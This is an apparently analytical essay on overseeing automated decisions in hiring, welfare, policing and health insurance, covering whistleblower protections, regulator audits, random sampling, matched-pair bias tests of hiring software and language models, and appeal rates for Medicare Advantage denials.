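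Many important systems are harder for outsiders to test. Only a social worker can run a child welfare assessment, for example, whereas anyone can upload a photo to a website. Johnson and colleagues describe how critics have worked around this. When Missouri published a plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, legal aid organizations and researchers asked home care nurses to fill out the assessment for 1,200 patients. The researchers found that the algorithm contained logical errors and would severely cut care for a large group of residents. In Spain, the interior ministry refused to let outsiders audit its software for assessing the risk of domestic violence, so the nonprofit Eticas interviewed women who had gone through the assessment.

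Individuals have a legal right to request their data, but according to Edwards and Veale, mainly journalists and insiders who know how a company organizes its data use these requests effectively. The GDPR's information rights may therefore contribute more to oversight than one would expect from the small number of ordinary requests.

### Users who compare results

People without technical training can detect faults by comparing how a system treats them. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing. In one of their cases, a white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the researcher. Other users tried their own photos, posted the results and challenged each other's explanations. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but those tests did not account for how people would use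 it. The company later stopped cropping images this way.

Users may notice problems that developers would not think to check for. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. After release, the team learned that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. A worshipper could see that mistake at once without knowing how the software worked.

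This method suits decisions that people can see and repeat. A Twitter user can upload 20 photos in an afternoon, but a woman who is rejected for a job can't easily apply again as a man. Sometimes volunteers can pool what they see. During a British general election, people installed a browser tool called WhoTargetsMe that recorded the political advertisements they received. This let researchers study advertising that outsiders could not otherwise observe. As Edwards and Veale point out, the volunteers were not representative of voters, so the data gave only a partial picture.

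### Employees who report from inside

An employee may be able to see all three kinds of hidden wrong. A data analyst at the recruitment company could know whom the software never showed to an employer, why it marked people down, and how often it rejected women. But the company controls the analyst's job. Raji and colleagues cite Google's dismissal of researchers who criticized large language models and reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

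The EU now gives insiders fairly broad protection on paper. Its Whistleblowing Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. The Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff. They need only have had reasonable cause to believe that what they reported was true. An employer who punishes someone after a report has to show that the two were unconnected. Companies with at least 50 employees must have an internal reporting channel, but people can go straight to a public authority. The law protects those who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authority has failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

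For now, insiders have little to report under the AI Act about decisions on jobs or loans, because most of its duties for such systems do not start until December 2027. A bank clerk who approves each automated refusal after four seconds could still report a suspected breach of the GDPR, because the Directive already covers data protection. But Koivula and Koch do not list discrimination among the areas of law it covers. Unless national law goes further, an analyst who discovers that software rejects too many women may have to present the problem as a breach of some other law. Koivula and Koch also warn that some countries have put the Directive into national law incompletely, and that some authorities do not accept anonymous reports.

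The AI Office does accept them. Officials can ask an anonymous person further questions through a secure inbox in its reporting tool, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office has committed to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a report and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). However, the tool is for people who work with providers of general-purpose AI models, or of other systems that the office oversees, so the bank clerk would normally have to go to a national authority.

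The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal protections for private-sector workers generally depend on the type of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. It supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 that would also protect reports of "substantial and specific" dangers that are not illegal. Koch, who also co-wrote the EU guide, founded an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so these are advocates' assessments, although the gaps they identify are real.

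California's SB 53 protects employees of AI developers who disclose safety risks, but only risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. An employee who reports software that unfairly rejects 100 applicants for a payroll job would have to rely on ordinary whistleblower law, because the harm is far below SB 53's threshold. Ordinary law may protect them better than it would a colleague who reports a lawful danger, since discrimination in hiring is illegal.

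New York's attorney general has invited any worker with inside knowledge of illegal or unsafe AI development to report it, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Anonymity helps most when many people had access to the same information, because if only two analysts saw the rejection rates, the employer can guess who reported them.

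### What leads operators to abandon a system

Johnson and colleagues studied what happens after somebody raises an alarm. They searched research papers, news reports and three databases of AI incidents, and chose 40 campaigns with enough public documents to reconstruct a timeline. Sixteen took place outside the United States. In 24 of the 40 cases, the operator had abandoned the algorithm by the time the study was written. A system used by many police departments counted as abandoned once one of them had dropped it.

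The 60% success rate applies only to the well-documented campaigns that the researchers selected, which could not have included any against an algorithm that nobody discovered. The study is more useful for showing how the successful campaigns worked than for estimating how often outsiders succeed.

Most of the operators that gave up an algorithm did so by choice, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment when it decided to drop it, about two weeks after an Associated Press story about similar software. Operators were less likely to act when they settled a complaint privately. In some cases an overseer also acted after press coverage. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition on its customers after a Reuters investigation in 2020, and in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned it from using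 the technology for five years.

Going to court took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut care budgets. Few people could pay for that themselves, which supports the case for relying on organisations, though few of these could afford many such cases.

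Campaigns also worked faster against consumer products than against systems that organizations used to make decisions about other people. The National Eating Disorder Association shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of its harmful advice. Tessa's users knew they were talking to software and could copy what it wrote, whereas people scored by a government agency may not know the score exists. Scoring systems are also harder to remove, because the agency may need to train staff to make the decisions instead.

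The study was qualitative, so we can't tell from it how much each of these factors mattered, and operators may have had reasons they did not publish. It also found that an alarm often did little for those already harmed. Most operators that abandoned an algorithm after using it did not reconsider its past decisions. Idaho was an exception, since the settlement restored people's original budgets. A vendor that lost one customer could often keep selling to others. After Los Angeles stopped using the predictive-policing software PredPol, its maker changed the company's name and stayed in business.

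### Twenty months in Pittsburgh

In February 2017, Pittsburgh and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began a trial of software that predicted where crime would occur. The city did not tell residents or ask their views. Residents could find out only in October 2018, when the researchers published a paper evaluating the trial, according to the timeline by Johnson and colleagues.

A group of students at the university then filed public records requests, which revealed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was using the software to police. In June 2020, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, the students formed a coalition, held online teach-ins and collected about 3,600 signatures on a petition. The city replied that the trial had ended and that it no longer used predictive policing. In September 2020 the city council voted to ban it permanently.

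Supporters of this approach can point out that people in the affected neighborhoods did not have to detect the software themselves. Officers on patrol do not tell residents that a computer sent them, so even residents who objected to the patrols would have had no reason to complain about an algorithm. The students had the time and skills to file the requests, and they kept going for almost two years.

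But the information came from the people running the trial. Academics have good reasons to publish an evaluation, whereas a company selling the same software to the police might have kept it confidential. If the researchers had not published, the secret could have lasted much longer than 20 months. By the time the council acted, the city had already said the trial was over, so the ban protected residents mainly from future systems.

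### Whom the substitutes miss

Organisations and journalists choose their own targets. An advocacy group has to consider what its donors will support, and a newspaper has to consider what its readers will finish. A discriminatory facial recognition system makes a better story than software that misreads employment dates, even if the second harms more people. A group also may not speak for everyone affected. On collective rights over data, Tennison's *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?* cites Asaf Lubin's warning that "unjust collectives" might put the majority's interests ahead of a minority's.

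Different groups have different priorities, so a case that one ignores may interest another. Public money could also help, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider funding independent audits. Neither does much for people whose problem is too dull or too local to interest anyone.

A more serious limit is that outsiders cannot test a system they have never heard of. Johnson and colleagues recommend that operators publicly announce algorithms before using them, as Missouri did. In some ways it is easier to make a public announcement effective than a notice to each applicant, because the announcement works if a single reporter or legal aid lawyer reads it. Organisations and journalists therefore depend on disclosure too, although insiders do not, because they already know what their employer uses.

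The law can also shut out the people affected, even when everyone knows about the system. Many of the rights in data protection law belong to "data subjects", the people whom the data are about. Connected by Data, the British organization that published Tennison's article, asked the law firm AWO to analyze three hypothetical cases in which a system harms somebody else:

- A police force uses past crime data to allocate patrols, which leads to more stop and search in neighborhoods that it already over-polices.
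- A train company uses historic data to set surge prices that disadvantage passengers.
- A social media company removes legitimate posts, which affects people who wanted to read LGBTQ+ or non-English content.

A young man whom officers stop in one of those neighborhoods may not appear in the crime data, in which case a request for his own data would tell him nothing about why the patrol was there. A reader may not even know that the missing posts existed. AWO found that UK law protects such people less than it protects data subjects, and that it has gaps where the harm is indirect and spread over many people. They might instead use equality law or industry-specific rules, but they would face limits on who can bring a claim and would struggle to find out how the system worked.

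Organizations can only partly fill this gap. Article 80 of the GDPR helps them enforce data protection law, which may not cover the harm. A super-complaint does not depend on whose data the company used, so a consumer group could plausibly bring one about the train fares. But only designated bodies can make super-complaints, and they still need evidence. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information. Outsiders who test AI systems usually have no such access.

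## The case for direct inspection and testing

A regulator with the right legal powers can get records that outsiders can't. It could order the employer to hand over the results of all 1,000 applicants for the payroll job, without waiting for one of them to complain. A union with a tenth of the results could not rule out chance as the cause of the gap between women and men. In the full results, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion times. Some wrongs can be detected only in records like these, so somebody needs the power to demand them.

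Fairness is another argument for direct inspection. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, argues that individual members of the public should not bear the burden of recognizing and challenging harmful systems. Even under a complaints procedure that worked well, a person who had just lost a benefit would have to check the work of the agency that took it away. People with spare time, fluent English and some experience of dealing with officials would manage this more often than others. Random sampling gives every decision the same chance of being reviewed, whoever it affects.

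Many laws rely instead on a human to check each automated decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for this and compared them with research on how people work with algorithms. Most of the research suggested that people can't reliably check the decisions. In more recent University of Washington experiments, described in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, human reviewers mostly failed to catch biased recommendations. Green adds that human review can make things worse, because the agency feels safe using a faulty algorithm and can blame a junior employee when it goes wrong.

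Green proposes that institutions do the overseeing. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, with evidence that any human review it plans works. It could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This could stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but not one that starts to fail after years of use. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposals also cover systems already in use. They include periodic audits, compulsory incident reports, expiring approvals for high-risk systems, and an independent authority with enforcement powers.

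### Testing landlords

For more than 30 years, the US government has used tests to look for housing discrimination that can be hidden from its victims. A Black woman who is politely told that no apartment is available has no way of knowing what the agent told a white woman the day before. The Habitat Group, which writes for property managers, describes a federal lawsuit alleging that a housing authority's staff showed a white tester three vacant apartments and told a Black tester the next day that there were none.

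The two testers were conducting an in-person matched-pair test. NLIHC's *HUD Study Finds that Minorities Still Face Unequal Treatment from Housing Providers* explains that the method is useful because it detects discrimination that the victim can't readily see.

The government used to rely on alarms for housing discrimination too. Until 1991 it mostly negotiated with suspected offenders and supported private lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Use of Housing Bias Testers Seen as Powerful Yet Controversial Tool*. Then Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to make testing compulsory. It never became law, but the Justice Department began testing. According to the department's *Fair Housing Testing Program*, it has since used its testers' evidence to resolve 111 cases about patterns of discrimination. An earlier version of that page shows that most of the cases it had filed by 2012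 alleged that agents had misrepresented which homes were available or offered different terms to different people.

That is only three or four cases a year for the whole country. The program may still influence landlords it never tests, since The Habitat Group warns property managers that they are unlikely to know when a caller is a tester.

Testing can also measure how common a wrong is, which complaints can't do. In 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) sent out pairs of trained testers, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, for its study *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*. They carried out 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. HUD reported that providers rarely refused anyone an appointment, but that less blatant unequal treatment persisted. Someone who saw one apartment when a white visitor would have seen two would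 probably not have noticed anything to complain about.

Private organizations do some of this work. The Justice Department uses its own staff and also hires fair housing groups, and a legal aid organization ran the tests behind the lawsuit over the three apartments. But the department decides where to test and can sue a landlord based on the results.

### Getting the list and the logs

Police-patrol oversight of decisions made by AI starts with a list of the systems in use. To identify and inspect the systems that could do the most harm, the overseer needs to know what each one decides, who supplied it, and roughly how many people it affects.

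An inspector also needs the logs. A useful log records what information the software had about each person, what it produced, what the operator did with the result, and what the human reviewer did. If a bank claims that its clerks study every refusal, the log can show whether they opened each file and how long they kept it open.

Logs can also reveal unseen decisions, such as how low the software ranked a woman's CV in a recruiter's database search.

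It sometimes makes more sense to ask the software's vendor for logs than to ask each employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that asked job applicants to play online games and used the results to recommend some of them to employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. No single employer could have seen this in its own records, and a rejected applicant might not have known that the same vendor had screened all ten applications.

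### Drawing a sample and deciding again

Nobody can re-examine a million decisions by hand, so the overseer draws a random sample. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, and so have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the overseer must check roughly 3/*p* cases.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases to check if reviewers recognize every error | Cases to check if they recognize half |
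|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of cases an overseer needs to check hardly depends on the total number of decisions. At a 1% error rate, the overseer would need about 260 cases from an employer that made 1,000 decisions and about 300 from a lender that made ten million. The lender would have wronged 100,000 people, and checking 300 files would probably show that something was wrong even if none of those people had complained.

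If each file takes 20 minutes, checking 300 files at one company would take 100 hours. Colorado budgeted for 0.4 of an employee, or about 800 hours a year, to enforce its new law. That person could check eight companies a year if they did nothing else.

An overseer can't tell from one error how common errors are. If reviewers find three errors in 300 decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. A sample of 300 can show that a problem exists and rule out a very large one, but the overseer needs a bigger sample to tell whether a system is better or worse than the clerks it replaced.

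The reviewers should decide each sampled case before they see the software's decision, then compare the two, because Green's evidence suggests they may otherwise simply follow the software. Not every difference is an error, since two experienced recruiters will often disagree about the same CV. But if the software read 2024 as 2004 and concluded that the payroll clerk had no recent experience, any reviewer who looked at the dates would spot the mistake.

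A reviewer can't spot some errors from the file alone, such as a phone bill that belonged to a previous tenant. The overseer can look for these errors by telephoning some of the people in the sample and asking whether their information is correct. This still uses what only those people know, but doesn't depend on them to complain first.

### Comparing groups

Re-deciding cases one at a time won't expose an unfair pattern if each decision looks reasonable by itself. The overseer also has to compare how often the system selects people from different groups.

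US regulators use the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring process may warrant investigation if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. If an employer selects 20% of men, the threshold for women is 16%. In the payroll example, the software selected 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 67%.

Smaller gaps need a lot of data. To detect a difference between 20% and 16%, the overseer needs about:

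(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,440 people in each group.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The same ratio is easier to detect when the rates are higher. With selection rates of 58% and 46%, about 270 people in each group would be enough.

Pooling data from many jobs gives a larger sample but can hide discrimination in individual jobs. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had earlier pooled the data in the same way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, as US guidelines require, they found that 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black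 applicants had an adverse impact on them, even after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a plain-language account of the same study, explains how this can happen. If software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the high and low rates cancel out in the average. The account estimates that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have advanced if the software had recommended them at the same rate as the most-favored group.

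These figures are limited because about 60% of applicants had no race on record, and because they measure recommendations rather than job offers. An average position also had fewer than 90 applicants who said they were Black, so the test would miss a gap of 58% against 46% about half the time. A position that passed was therefore not necessarily fair.

### Matched-pair tests of hiring models

A gap in results between groups doesn't show why the software treats them differently. One group may have more experience on average, and the employer will cite that as the reason. In a matched-pair test, the two applications differ in only one trait, so only that trait can have caused a consistent difference in the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to studies in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications under distinctively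 white or Black names and counted the replies.

Software is in one way easier to test than a landlord. An overseer with access to a hiring model can test it on thousands of fictitious candidates, whereas a landlord who received that many fictitious applications would eventually notice they were fake.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on matched pairs of job candidates. They made four pairs for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview.

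The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white candidate 953 times and only the Black candidate 443 times. No newer model significantly favored white names. Nine of the 13 favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results could be chance given the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favored women, one by 5.80 points.

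An applicant could hardly detect a gap of two points, but an overseer could, with far fewer pairs than Gao and colleagues used. Based on the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 1,000 pairs would give an 80% chance of finding it. Comparing two groups of unrelated applicants would take about 2,850 people in each. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that Wharton researchers had this problem when they compared selection rates. The results were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers instead changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts.

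Gao and colleagues tested the models directly, using a short instruction, and did not test the products that employers buy. A vendor may add its own instructions, remove names or combine the model with other software. Any of these changes could alter the result, so an overseer would have to test the finished product.

The results also differ widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's models favored white names in 2023 and slightly favored Black names in 2024, and a 2026 model showed no significant gap. If a vendor switches models, last year's audit could be wrong even about which group the software favors. This is a good reason to keep inspecting software after it is approved for use, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes.

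Matched pairs would also have missed the payroll clerk's case. The software marked her down for a fourteen-month gap in employment, so it would reject her CV with either a woman's name or a man's. A tester would need another pair, identical except for the gap, to learn that the gap matters, and a comparison between groups to learn that it mostly hurts women. The games that pymetrics used had no names to change. An overseer therefore needs matched pairs, group comparisons and the logs.

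### What British employers told the regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took a first step towards this kind of patrol in recruitment. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers over about ten months for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. It concluded that many were probably making decisions by software alone, without all the safeguards the law requires.

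Most of the employers said that their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the software alone has decided to reject the red candidates, even though a human clicked the button. So two applicants for the same job can get different legal protection, and the applicant whose application nobody properly read needs it most.

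Since these employers believed a manager had made the decision, they didn't fully inform candidates about the software's role. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, but a rejected candidate would have had little idea what to contest. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many employers also hadn't fully assessed whether their results were biased, though a few reviewed them regularly.

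The ICO has examined automated hiring without depending on a complaint from a candidate. In 2024 it audited developers of recruitment software and made almost 300 recommendations. Its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that, after a study, the regulator wrote to 16 organizations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and they committed to acting on its recommendations.

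But the employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO says this was not an audit or investigation. An employer with something to hide could have declined, so the situation elsewhere may well be worse. On the other hand, the ICO may have approached employers that used a lot of automation, so its findings are not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Its officials also studied how employers ran their hiring rather than what happened to candidates, so they can report that safeguards were missing but not how many people lost a job they should have got.

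### Systems missing from the list

An overseer can't inspect a system it doesn't know about, and governments have had trouble listing even their own. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's use of AI in 2023 and did a follow-up audit in 2026. The city still had no complete inventory, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It relied on its agencies to report their own systems, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations and had not finished work such as monitoring accuracy and bias. A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools.

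New York State's own list of its AI programs is thinner. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) found that only 13 of about 100 state agencies had reported any AI that could directly affect the public, 19 programs in total. The motor vehicles department listed a tool for translating forms, but not the facial recognition software it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The state's technology office had not independently checked the entries.

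An incomplete list of AI systems is a serious problem for police-patrol oversight, because the systems that agencies leave off could be the ones that most need inspection. But it also hampers journalists and legal aid lawyers.

An overseer can also check a list without relying on the agencies' honesty. Zou found in state contract records that two agencies used the same threat-monitoring software, though only one had reported it. An auditor could check every contract this way, and a vendor under investigation could be required to list its customers. A government could also refuse to pay for software that isn't on the register, which would probably improve reporting faster than another reminder. That rule would not cover free tools or tools that staff build themselves.

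### Audits that check the wrong things

Auditors can also spend their time checking that the right documents exist. An employer may have a policy on bias, a completed risk assessment and a named person in charge, and still use software that rejects too many women. The ICO's study and the Comptroller's audit both looked mainly at procedures, which are easier to examine than outcomes.

The pymetrics case shows how much a checklist audit can miss. The company said it removed bias from every model before use. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own analysis of the pooled results was also reassuring. An auditor could have ticked every box, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact when they examined what the software had recommended for each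 job.

This is a reason to keep inspections but have them examine outcomes. If the law tells auditors to re-decide a random sample of cases and compare outcomes between groups within each job, an operator can't pass just by producing a policy. Auditors could still do this badly, but someone else could check their figures.

They also depend on the operator for evidence. Bommasani and colleagues had an agreement under which pymetrics could not edit, restrict or veto their research, but they still relied on the company choosing to share its data, which most companies don't do. An overseer with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, although a dishonest operator could still leave things out of the logs. The overseer could guard against this by submitting fictitious applications, as housing testers do, and checking that they appear in the logs with the right results.

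Private auditors have a further reason to be lenient with a company if it pays them. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, and mistakes could badly hurt third parties. The paper is about the most advanced AI models, not hiring or credit software, but the same conditions often apply to decisions about people. In hiring, for example, the applicant is a third party to the contract between the employer and the vendor, who may both want a clean report.

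Public auditors need staff, though. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States. Re-deciding 300 files needs fewer specialists than examining the inside of a model, but there are far more employers than companies that build advanced AI.

### When each overseer waits for another

An inspection may go unfunded even if it is worth its cost. A faulty hiring system in an EU country could concern both the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority that enforces the AI Act. Suppose an inspection would cost €80,000, and finding the fault would be worth €60,000 to each authority. Together they would gain €120,000, which is more than the inspection costs. But neither will pay €80,000 to gain €60,000, so the inspection won't happen unless they share the cost.

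*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) presents a formal model in which two legislative overseers can each pay for an audit of the same agency, and both learn what either audit finds. They may audit too little even though they want the same things from the agency. Better audits don't necessarily help, because each overseer has less reason to audit if it expects the other to do it well. The model also includes benefits that only the auditing overseer gets, such as publicity, and for some costs and benefits the two audit as much as they should.

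Gailmard's argument covers any oversight that uses the overseer's resources, including fire alarms. But McCubbins and Schwartz expected alarms to use mostly other people's resources, so the argument should count more against patrols.

US housing enforcement may be an example. Congress gave HUD the power to open its own investigations in 1988, and the Justice Department set up its testing program three years later. ProPublica's *No Sting Feds Won't Go Undercover to Prove Housing Discrimination* reported that HUD still did not use systematic testing to bring its own cases. A former HUD assistant secretary said the department had not explained why. It may have been leaving the work to the Justice Department. Something similar seems to be happening with AI in New York State. The head of the state's technology office told a budget hearing that agencies using risky software "are responsible for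 taking the risk". The office has since dropped a rule that would have required some agencies to assess their systems jointly with the office.

A legislature can reduce this problem by making one body responsible, giving it a budget it can't spend on other work, and requiring a minimum number of inspections each year. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposed authority would have a clear mandate and adequate resources, and would answer to Parliament. But the legislature still has to vote for the money every year, even after years when the inspectors found little.

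The New York City Council has ordered the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze the city's algorithms, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. When Route Fifty reported on the Comptroller's audit, the budget included six positions for the office, but the city had announced nothing more about the office's plans or work.

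## How often people harmed by automated decisions complain

Police-patrol oversight needs money that a legislature may not provide, so it matters how reliably affected people notice a wrong and complain. The best figures come from American health insurance, where most of the conditions for fire-alarm oversight are met. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment knows about the refusal and which company made it, and usually has a doctor who thinks the company is wrong.

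### Appeals against denied medical care

More than half of the people on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older Americans, get it through private plans called Medicare Advantage. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a study by the health policy research organization KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

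KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 67% success rate for appeals in 2025. This figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the latest figure for the share of denials that people appeal is still 11.5%.

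The 11.5% appeal rate can differ from the alarm rate, the share of wrongful denials that people appeal, because many denials are correct and nobody should appeal them. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer was wrong, because the doctor may have left out a document the first time. But suppose that every reversal corrected a wrongful denial. Patients and doctors then caught about 380,000 wrongful denials, and nobody appealed some 3.6 million other denials. If 10% of the unappealed denials were also wrong, the alarm rate was about 51%. If 25% were wrong, it was about 30%, and if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was 11.5%. An overseer could estimate the actual rate by re-deciding a random sample of the unappealed denials.

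Figures for care after a hospital stay give some idea of when people bother. The inspector general of the US health department studied three kinds of facility, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets the results beside what traditional Medicare pays for an average stay:

| Facility | Average payment per stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
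|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

People appealed more often when the care cost more, as one would expect if they weigh the effort against the stakes. But patients in long-term care hospitals are also sicker, and their doctors may push harder for an appeal.

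The most worrying figures are for skilled nursing, where patients and doctors appealed 18 of every 100 denials and won about 17, while the other 82 stood. HHS OIG's summary, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), raises concerns about those unappealed denials. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth, which had the highest overall denial rate in KFF's figures for 2024, reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed.

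KFF suggests that an insurer might reverse its denials on appeal so readily because any denial it upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's official quality rating. If the insurer expects few appeals, reversing those few may cost it less than improving its first decisions.

Doctors are better placed to complain than almost anyone else affected by these decisions, but they often don't. *Model act on insurer’s use of AI*, a presentation for the American Medical Association (Carroll, 2025), cites a survey in which only 20% of physicians said they always appeal a denial. Their reasons for not appealing included the result they expected, a lack of resources, and the urgency of the care. For example, a patient recovering from a stroke needs a place to go this week, so the family may accept whatever the insurer will cover instead of waiting for an appeal.

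Appeals are rarer still on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that consumers appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied claims, and that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. These claims were filed after treatment, and insurers denied many of them for administrative reasons, so the comparison with Medicare Advantage is loose. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

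### What part AI plays in the denials

Public figures don't show how many of these denials involved AI. KFF's counts include every denial, whether software, a nurse or a doctor made the decision.

Most of the evidence about AI concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles care after hospital stays for several insurers. It processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's study and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. The health news site STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's projections, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. UnitedHealth calls the tool "a guide" and, in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, says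 that only medical directors make coverage decisions.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on more than 280,000 pages of insurers' documents. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. In an early test, one of its models increased denials because, according to the company's minutes, it found evidence that the original reviewers had missed. More denials could therefore mean more mistakes or fewer. The Senate staff left open whether software or human discretion led to the denials.

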